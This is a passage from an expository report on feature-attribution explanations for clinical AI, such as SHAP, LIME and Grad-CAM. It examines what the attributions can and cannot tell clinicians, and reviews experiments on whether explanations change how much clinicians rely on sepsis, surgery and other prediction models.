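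They argue that the right choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose, and they tested this in two settings. In a model of loan defaults, they reset applicants' characteristics to the average one at a time, starting with the largest attribution. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, they found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking, because it spread credit to genes that carried similar information.

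A dashboard is supposed to explain the model's score, so interventional averaging seems the better fit. The Duke physician who suspected that Sepsis Watch was reacting to blood culture orders wanted to know what the model used. With conditional averaging, a culture order could get a bar on the chart even if the model ignored it. However, Sarpong and Commey cite risk management researchers who prefer conditional averaging, because testing a model on implausible cases can exaggerate the attributions of closely correlated inputs. The chart looks the same either way, so readers depend on the developer to tell them which method it uses.

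### Too many combinations

Three inputs, each either known or unknown, have eight possible combinations. Each additional input doubles that, so n inputs have 2ⁿ. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, or roughly a million combinations. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes, has 66 inputs and therefore about 74 quintillion combinations. A computer that evaluated a billion combinations a second would need more than 2,300 years to explain one score.

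The software can get around this by picking some orders of arrival at random, calculating each input's contribution in those, and averaging the results. The estimate is right on average but varies from run to run, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples combinations of known inputs instead of orders. It records the model's prediction for each combination, then fits a simple formula that starts from the average prediction and adds a fixed number of points for each known input. The fit gives most weight to combinations in which very few or nearly all inputs are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighted fit gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every combination, so fitting only a sample gives approximations.

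TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues introduced, computes exact attributions for tree models, which include Epic's second version. A decision tree checks only a few inputs on the way to each result, so most combinations lead to the same places and TreeSHAP does not have to try them separately. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of end points per tree times the square of the depth, which is about 2.3 million steps for 1,000 trees with 64 end points and a depth of 6. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that for their chronic kidney disease dataset, general-purpose sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for the basic attributions and more than three years for the interactions. Later algorithms, such as *Linear TreeShap* (2022), are even faster than TreeSHAP.

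TreeSHAP is exact in the sense that it has no sampling error. But it has two versions, one interventional and one that approximates conditional averaging, and they produce different attributions when inputs are correlated.

### LIME

LIME, the method behind the HIV prototype in the previous section, is slightly older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It is based on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave simply for patients very similar to the one in question.

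The software makes thousands of copies of the patient's record, changes or removes some of the details in each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum of a handful of inputs to the model's predictions, giving priority to matching the predictions for the copies most like the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

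Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a doctor who sees this list can use medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction, which is close to steps 4 and 5 of the argument for dashboards. They also describe a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it could look accurate in testing and be useless on new patients, but an explanation that listed the ID number as a reason would expose the problem at once.

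Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a simple sum to the model's predictions on altered copies of the patient's data, and differ mainly in how they weight the copies. LIME's developers chose its weights by judgement, so its attributions need not add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. The attributions also depend on how similar a copy has to be to the original to count as close.

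### Grad-CAM

An image can have a million pixels, so a list of each pixel's contribution is of little use. Programs that read X-rays usually show a saliency map instead, which is a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction. Grad-CAM is a common way to make one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues first demonstrated it on everyday photographs in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

It works on convolutional neural networks, which detect simple patterns such as edges in their early layers and combine them into more complex ones later. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each complex pattern appears. To explain a prediction of pneumonia, for example, the software takes these steps:

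1. It runs the image through the network and notes the score for pneumonia.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates how much the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients across each map, which gives the map a single weight. A pattern that pushes the score up gets a positive weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together.
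5. It sets negative values to zero, enlarges the result to the size of the image and displays it in colour on top.

The process is very fast because it takes only one run forwards through the network and part of a run backwards. But the heat map is blurry. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 cells by 14, so on a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would cover a square 2.5 centimetres across. Step 5 also discards any evidence against the diagnosis. Unlike a SHAP chart, the map does not divide a difference in predictions among the inputs, so a red patch has no value in percentage points.

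### What appears on the screen

The simplest display lists the factors with the largest attributions. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis system, showed nurses a list like this. A list is quick to read, but without numbers a nurse cannot tell whether the first factor accounts for most of the score or only slightly more than the second.

A bar chart also shows the size and direction of each input's contribution. Rago and colleagues' SHAP chart for QCancer shows the six largest contributions, with red bars for inputs that raised the risk and blue bars for those that lowered it. Next to each bar are the patient's value and, in grey, the baseline value, so the reader can see that the chart compares a 65-year-old with a 40-year-old. When a chart shows only the largest contributions, the bars don't add up to the full difference from the baseline unless the designer adds one for "other factors".

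A waterfall chart places the bars end to end. For the invented patient, it starts at the ward average of 2% and rises by 12 points to 14% for lactate, by 9 to 23% for heart rate, and by 3 to 26% for age. The last bar always ends at the prediction, but the values in between are easy to misread. The risk based on lactate alone is 8%, for example, but a reader could easily take it to be the 14% shown after the lactate bar.

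Many systems calculate attributions in log-odds instead of percentage points. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 26% is odds of 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or 0.35. Adding log-odds multiplies the odds and can never push a risk below 0% or above 100%. Converting the patient's eight risks to log-odds and averaging over the same six orders gives multipliers for her odds of about 4.3 for lactate, 2.8 for heart rate and 1.4 for age. Together they raise the odds 17-fold, although her risk is only 13 times the average.

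### An early test in the operating room

Prescience, which predicts hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) during surgery, was one of the first medical systems to use Shapley values, and it displayed its explanations as multipliers of this kind. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes the system in detail. The journal version appeared in 2018.

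The team trained tree ensembles on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. One model predicted before surgery whether the patient's oxygen saturation would fall to 92% or lower at any point. Another used 3,905 features to predict, minute by minute, whether this would happen in the next five minutes. Because anaesthesiologists could not read thousands of bars, the software combined related features, such as several moving averages of the same measurement, into one. It used 20 typical records to stand in for unknown inputs and produced an explanation in under five seconds.

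In one example, the display showed the patient's odds of hypoxaemia as 2.4 times the normal level. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and all other factors together by 1.2. Purple bars marked factors that raised the risk and green bars those that lowered it. An anaesthesiologist cannot change the patient's weight during an operation but can adjust the ventilator, and Lundberg, Nair and colleagues saw identifying such adjustable factors as a main benefit of the breakdown.

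In a test of the system, five anaesthesiologists reviewed replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had Prescience's score and explanation for about half the cases and only the ordinary patient data for the others. The table shows the area under the curve (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
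|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a great deal, and the team estimated that the system might help anaesthesiologists anticipate 30% of such events, up from an assumed 15% now. That estimate extrapolates from five doctors watching recordings to every operation in the United States.

The experiment is weak evidence that explanations help, because no doctor saw the score without one, and all of the improvement could have come from the score. Doctors using Prescience also did slightly worse than Prescience alone. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues conclude that when doctors moved away from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. This is under-reliance as defined in the first section, and it occurred even with the explanation on the screen.

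The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team planned to refine the system and its interface before hospitals used it in operating rooms. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia research, but clinicians still use few of the prediction models at the bedside.

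## What an attribution does not tell a clinician

The hypothetical patient's dashboard attributes 12 percentage points of her predicted risk to lactate, 9 to heart rate and 3 to age. Step 3 of the argument is that bars like these show a clinician the grounds for the output. Whether they do depends on what the clinician wants to know. A clinician looking at the lactate bar might have any of four questions.

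| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| What moved the score? | A feature attribution, for a stated comparison group |
| What is making the patient ill? | Examination, blood cultures, scans |
| What would help her if someone changed it? | Evidence about the effects of treatment |
| How likely is the score to be wrong? | The model's record on similar patients, and a check of her data |

The attribution shows only what moved the score. A clinician can easily mistake it for an answer to the other three questions, because the same lactate result matters to all four.

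### The comparison group

SHAP attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average for a comparison group. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. When the invented patient is compared with everyone on the ward, her attributions sum to 24 percentage points. Suppose the hospital instead compares her with patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, and whose predicted risk averages 20%. Her attributions now sum to 6 points, although she, the model and her predicted risk of 26% are unchanged.

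Individual bars can even change direction when the comparison group changes. If the suspected patients tend to have higher lactates than hers, her lactate bar might be −3 points, with 4 for heart rate and 5 for age. A nurse who saw the ward comparison would take lactate as the main reason for concern, while a doctor who saw the other chart might find it mildly reassuring. Both charts would be correct. The ward comparison suits a nurse deciding whom to check first, and the comparison with suspected patients suits a doctor deciding which of them to treat first. In a label such as "compared with average", the average could be that of either group or of the developer's training data, which may come from other hospitals.

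### What is making the patient ill

A prediction model learns which measurements tend to occur with sepsis, regardless of why they do. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake these associations for causes, even though some are artifacts of the training data. Even a sound association doesn't establish the diagnosis, because the invented patient's attribution bars would be the same if she were bleeding.

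The causal reading is especially risky when a model has learned from what clinicians do. For example, a sepsis model might have an input for whether anyone has ordered a lactate test. Doctors order the test when they are worried, so patients with an order have sepsis more often, and the model raises their predicted risk. The chart then shows a bar of 8 points labelled "lactate ordered". The bar describes the score accurately, but the doctor learns from it only that somebody was worried about the patient.

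Suppose the hospital starts testing everyone on admission. An order no longer means that anyone is worried, but the model still adds points for it and so overestimates the risk of most patients. If the developers keep the old comparison group, the chart still shows the 8-point bar. If they update the group to current patients, all of whom have an order, the bar disappears because the patient no longer differs from the group in this respect. The model still adds the points, but clinicians can no longer see this in the chart.

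Treatment can reverse the association between a risk factor and an outcome. *AI explainability in clinical settings needs work*, an unsigned blog post, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive. A SHAP chart would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the model's score. A doctor who concluded that asthma was protective and kept such a patient out of intensive care would have withheld the treatment that lowered the risk.

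### What would help if someone changed it

The developers of Prescience, the operating-room system in the previous section, hoped that its bars would show anaesthesiologists what they could adjust, such as the volume of each breath. This works only if changing the input lowers the score and whatever lowers the score also helps the patient.

A treatment can lower a patient's risk score without making her healthier. For example, a drug that slowed the invented patient's heart would lower her score but leave the infection untreated. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend the use of explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept that an attribution is not evidence about a treatment's effect unless the model is causal.

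An attribution does not reliably show which way the score would move if the feature changed. Suppose a model uses only body temperature and its average prediction is 5%. Both fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of sepsis, so the model gives a 15% risk to one patient at 39.5°C and to another at 35.5°C. Temperature has an attribution of +10 points for both patients, but a slightly higher temperature would raise the first patient's score and lower the second's. A third patient, at 38°C, gets the average prediction and so has an attribution of zero, although another half a degree might change the score sharply.

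Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of real cancer trial data in which researchers made this kind of inference, taking a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They imagine a user who sees only the attributions and has to tell which of two ways the model behaves near this patient, for example whether its predicted risk rises or falls with lactate. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has completeness and that, when inputs do not interact, treats each one separately. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

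1. The input can take any value in a range around the patient's own, and the comparison group includes values outside the range that interests the user.
2. The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The proof builds two models that a reader of the chart cannot tell apart. Take a model in which risk rises with lactate near the patient's value. Changing its predictions only for lactate levels outside the range changes the comparison average, and with it the lactate bar, which can be set to any height, such as 5 points. The same trick works for a model in which risk falls with lactate. Both models now have a 5-point bar, so the bar is no help in deciding between them. For any rule that a user might apply to the attributions, the result is:

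specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here means the rule's lowest success rate on any falling model, and specificity means its lowest success rate on any rising model. A rule that recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time must fail at least 80% of the time on some rising model. Someone could do equally well by guessing without looking at the chart.

This is a worst case across a family of models, and attributions may be more informative for the particular model a hospital buys. If a model adds up weighted inputs, the attributions show how its prediction changes with each one. Epic's second sepsis model is a tree ensemble, whose predictions move in steps, so it does not strictly meet the second assumption, but the temperature example works just as well with trees.

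Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case and found that, in one very simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tabular datasets covered wine, credit, chess, proteins and shellfish, so the size of the problem in hospital data is unknown.

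A simple remedy is to change the input and run the model again. In one worked example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. A doctor with one specific question needs far fewer. A dashboard that let the doctor replace a lactate of 4 with a lactate of 2 could show the new score after a single run. The new score would be correct, but it would not show how lowering the lactate would affect the patient.

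### How likely the score is to be wrong

Feature attributions add up to the prediction whether or not the prediction is accurate. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, and for a plain model of that type the attributions are exact and easy to calculate. In log-odds, each attribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Even if a dashboard had shown correct attributions for every score, the model would still have missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

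Attributions can expose one kind of error, a wrong input. A blood sample that waits too long for analysis can give a falsely high lactate. Half of the invented patient's 24 points come from lactate, so a doctor who doubts the sample has a good reason to repeat the test before acting on the score. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar use, in which a doctor sees a laboratory result charted as harmless, finds it worrying, and decides not to trust the prediction.

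Both checks require the doctor to already suspect a problem, and neither gives a probability of error. Röber and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians wanted a certainty score next to the output. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi similarly argued in a 2020 talk that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population in its training data. The bar chart can look ordinary even for a patient unlike anyone in that data.

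### Maps that ignore the model

Some explanations of images do not even show what moved the score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained image network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output end. By the last step the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should look very different.

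When the model's weights were randomised, maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM, the method in the previous section, passed the test because their maps did change. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the prediction, but the outline of a bird in one photograph was still recognisable.

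Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise answers unrelated to the pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Similarly, a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses could produce a heat map that traced the lungs, and a radiologist would not be able to detect the problem from the map.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images partly explains these results. If an image contains a single object in the centre, a map may highlight it even for an untrained network, because there is little else to highlight. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one of the two determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network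 and both halves for the untrained ones. They still think that a map should depend on the model, but conclude that passing such a test is not enough to show which method is better.

Developers still test explanations by randomising the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image model with explanations built into its design, and its maps change considerably under this test.

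None of these experiments used medical images. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* summarises one that did, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. They tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays showing ten common conditions. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the disease. This could have two causes, which need different fixes. The map may show the wrong region as the one that influenced the model, or it may correctly show that the model relied on the wrong region.

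### Methods that disagree

Developers can choose from many attribution methods, which often produce different explanations for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The data scientists worried when methods differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. They did not mind differences in the size of the attributions, because they thought sizes were not comparable between methods.

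Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and everyday photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants by risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, two methods usually gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. For photographs, the correlation between rankings was 0.90 for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked regions of the image, and 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked individual pixels (1 would be perfect agreement).

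When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with machine learning, 86% of the responses were ones in which participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they did not know how to choose. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. In the previous section, three methods put the contribution of the invented patient's lactate at 19, 12 and 6 points, and each was the correct answer to a slightly different question. But a dashboard normally shows one chart, without the question it answers, so the clinician never learns that another method would have ranked a different input first.

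*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods give similar explanations of them. Developers would then not have to choose between conflicting methods, but the benefit to clinicians is doubtful because two methods can produce charts that mislead in the same way.

### Correlated inputs

In very ill patients, blood bicarbonate tends to fall as lactate rises, so two sepsis models could be equally accurate even if one relied mainly on lactate and the other mainly on bicarbonate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay the same from one model to the other, and put every pair of inputs in order. A faithful ranking puts lactate above bicarbonate for the first model and below it for the second, so any ranking that puts them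 in the same order for both must be unfaithful to one. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the core of the proof.

The attributions of two such inputs can differ greatly. For an idealised version of gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model Epic uses, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives an attribution ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, one bar would be about five times as long as the other. Experiments led to a modified formula, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern.

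When a vendor retrains its model, a patient's attribution chart might change even if their blood results and predicted risk stay the same. For example, lactate might be at the top before the update and bicarbonate afterwards. Both charts could be accurate about their own version of the model, but a doctor who treated the longest bar as the main medical finding would have changed their view of the patient for no medical reason.

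One fix is to show correlated inputs as a single bar. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if just one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes a neural network that learns groups of inputs and attributes its predictions to those groups. A single bar for lactate and bicarbonate on a sepsis dashboard would be less detailed but less likely to change with every update.

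### The dispute in medicine

Two articles published in 2021 brought these doubts to a medical audience. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, opposed making explanations a condition for approving medical AI. Their central argument runs as follows:

1. The explanation of a black box usually comes from a second, simpler algorithm that imitates it.
2. The imitation cannot be perfect, or the two would not differ.
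3. The reasons it gives are therefore not necessarily the real reasons for the prediction.
4. Clinicians who accept them will think they understand the model better than they do, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

Babic and colleagues add that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that approximate reasons can make a mistake harder to investigate. Requiring explanations could also push developers towards models that are easier to approximate but less accurate. They would rather regulators asked for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where fairness may require a model simple enough to read directly, even if it is less accurate.

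The argument's first premise fits LIME well but not TreeSHAP, which divides up the model's own predictions instead of imitating the model, so its attributions can be exact. The warning about false understanding still applies, because a doctor can misread an exact attribution just as easily. For example, a doctor who sees +10 for a temperature of 35.5°C might wrongly infer that a higher temperature would be worse, even though the chart is correct.

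The other article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), is by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not decide whether to believe it about one patient. Users often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor may assume the model responded to the kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same pixels.

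Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mainly affects images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. They argue that an entry in a health record, such as glucose or body mass index, has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.) This answers only part of the objection, because a doctor who knows what a lactate of 4 means in a patient still doesn't know how the model used it. Half of the invented patient's lactate bar comes from interactions that the chart does not show. An absurd reason, such as a patient's ID number, is a good ground for doubting the score, but sensible reasons are much weaker evidence in its favour because false alarms can have them too.

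The stronger reply, from Cinà and colleagues, is that developers can use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial. With the pneumonia model, for example, a bar showing that asthma lowered the risk of death would have prompted someone to ask why. Ghassemi's talk also recommended explanations for auditing models, so the two sides are close on this point. Developers can compare thousands of charts, rerun the model with altered inputs and look up how the hospital treated the patients, whereas a nurse who sees the explanation in a pop-up has one chart and little time.

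Cinà and colleagues also compare misread explanations to p-values, which many researchers misunderstand but few want to abolish. They recommend better training for users. Training would help with some mistakes, such as reading a bar as a cause, but users still could not get an error rate from a chart that does not contain one. Newer methods have not ended the dispute. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability, inconsistency between methods and limited fidelity to the model as weaknesses of current explanations. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* finds all existing approaches somewhat unsatisfactory, but still calls for physicians to be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

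That more modest aim is achievable for a sepsis score from a tree ensemble. SHAP can show how far each input moved the score from a named group's average, and a careful developer could combine correlated inputs and mark those that only record what staff have done. Step 3 holds for such a dashboard if "grounds" means the inputs behind the score, but not if it means reasons to believe that the patient has sepsis, which a doctor needs before starting antibiotics.

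## Whether explanations make clinicians follow the algorithm more

Step 4 of the argument is that clinicians rely more on an output when they can see the reasons for it. Researchers have studied this by measuring which display clinicians prefer, how much they say they trust the system, and what they decide. Only the last of these measures reliance directly, and in some experiments clinicians' opinion of the system improved but their decisions hardly changed.

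### Which display clinicians prefer

All 30 clinicians in a study of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the sepsis test described in the first section, preferred the results screen that included feature attributions (SHAP values). Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 15 nurses and 15 providers (doctors and others who prescribe) the screen with and without SHAP values, using anonymised data from real patients. Each clinician completed eight assessments, and together they read the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240.

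The clinicians also reported in all 240 assessments that the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result, including the five assessments in which a clinician misread the values. Five is a small number, but these cases are a reason not to treat clinicians' feeling of understanding as proof that they understood.

The main outcomes were reading the values correctly and reporting better understanding, neither of which is a clinical decision. The comparison also favoured the fuller screen, because clinicians asked to choose between more and less information, with no patients waiting, have little reason to choose less.

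Watson and colleagues' later study of the test's accuracy lists Watson and three co-authors of the interpretability study as affiliated with Prenosis, the Chicago company that owns the test. The company benefits if clinicians like its display, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. Evidence about the test's effect on clinical decisions is still missing. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024), which Prenosis helped to fund, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues acknowledged that they had not assessed this effect. In their accuracy study of June 2026, Watson and colleagues still called for a prospective study of the test's clinical impact.

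Other research groups have found the same preference. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Participants compared SHAP with counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the inputs would have altered the prediction, and with Anchors, which gives short if-then rules. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to grasp. They valued the counterfactuals as a guide to action and found Anchors too superficial.

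Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to rate three kinds of explanation for predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed admission. They preferred SHAP for its simplicity. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half the predictions were wrong. Every prediction came with explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations increased agreement.

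### What clinicians say about trust

The evidence on trust is more mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase and three reported no effect. In the other two, trust could go up or down depending on the explanation.

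This tally makes the case for explanations look stronger than it is, because all five positive studies relied on self-reports. In the largest, 295 physicians in Taiwan answered a questionnaire, and those who found an AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it and use it. Physicians who already liked AI may have given higher ratings on all three measures. In another study, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

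A second X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, with 223 physicians, was among the studies that found little or no effect on trust. Some of the X-rays carried an annotation explaining the advice. The annotations also made little or no difference to physicians' confidence in their final diagnosis, but internists and emergency physicians diagnosed more accurately with them. Radiologists showed no clear benefit. An explanation can therefore change decisions without changing stated trust, or the reverse.

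In one of the studies with mixed results, 24 physicians and pharmacists worked on cancer prescriptions with an AI tool. Some skipped its explanations because they weren't interested, found them redundant or too complex, or didn't want to slow down.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared clinicians' attitudes to a model's output with and without an explanation. The explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, their trust or their understanding of how the model reached its recommendation. Clinicians found the tool slightly more helpful with an explanation when they felt unsure about a case, but that difference could have been due to chance.

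### Ordering blood before surgery

The best evidence for step 4 comes from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). In this experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations decided written cases, saw an AI system's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour any one.

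The weight of advice, which runs from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted), averaged about 0.50 when clinicians saw only the algorithm's result. It rose to 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP explanation, and to 0.73 when they saw a clinical interpretation as well. Their stated trust, satisfaction and usability ratings also rose.

The doctor in the first section put the invented patient's risk of sepsis at 10% before seeing the model's 26%. A weight of 0.50 would bring the doctor's final estimate to 18%, a weight of 0.61 to just under 20%, and a weight of 0.73 to nearly 22%. If this doctor orders blood cultures only when the risk reaches 20%, SHAP alone would change the estimate without affecting the patient's care.

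The results differ greatly between groups, which the averages don't show. In the table, p is the probability of differences among the three displays at least as large as those observed if the display had no effect.

| Group | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
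| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |

Faculty, the most senior of the three ranks, gave the bare result the least weight, and the explanations raised their weight of advice the most. In surgical departments, however, SHAP raised the weight of advice by only 0.02, and even the clinical interpretation made no significant difference. The average score on the trust questionnaire still rose more in surgical departments (from 25.1 to 30.9) than in medical ones (from 26.4 to 30.5), so the questionnaire alone would have made the explanations look successful in surgical departments.

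Judging by how their averages combine, these subgroups included only about 11 faculty members and 20 people from surgical departments, so a real effect among the surgical staff could have gone undetected. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also tended to accept more of its advice.

The experiment has two larger problems. Nobody saw the clinical interpretation without SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether the chart contributed anything to the final 0.73. It also measured how far clinicians moved towards the advice without scoring good and bad advice separately. The higher weights mean better decisions if all the advice was good, but part of the increase was over-reliance if some of it was bad. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to include wrong advice and count how often clinicians follow it.

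*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found that decisions changed, but not because of feature attribution in particular. On average, participants recommended a confirmatory test for 30% of negative cases when they had the Centor score, a standard bedside checklist, and for 51% when they had an AI prediction with its feature contributions. The figure was 45% when the screen showed how accurate the AI was and 40% when it showed similar examples, and the differences among the three AI displays could be due to chance. Clinicians may also order a test because they doubt the prediction, so more testing does not necessarily mean more reliance.

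### Treating sepsis in intensive care

Two experiments on sepsis treatment found no measurable gain from explanations. Both used the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements and recommends for each group the treatment estimated from past intensive care records to give the best survival.

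In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose both doses for a series of patients. For some patients, a doctor saw only the medical record. For others, the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with a list of the five features that mattered most. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the dose.

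The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. For vasopressors, the average shift was the same either way. The doctors took about as long to decide in every condition, which may mean that they paid little attention to the explanation. The researchers counted shifts in either direction, so the result shows how much the display influenced doctors, not how closely they followed it.

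The doctors also rated the explanations low for usefulness, with trainees averaging 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors who gave higher ratings followed the explained recommendations no more closely than the others. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging medical explanations by what clinicians say about them.

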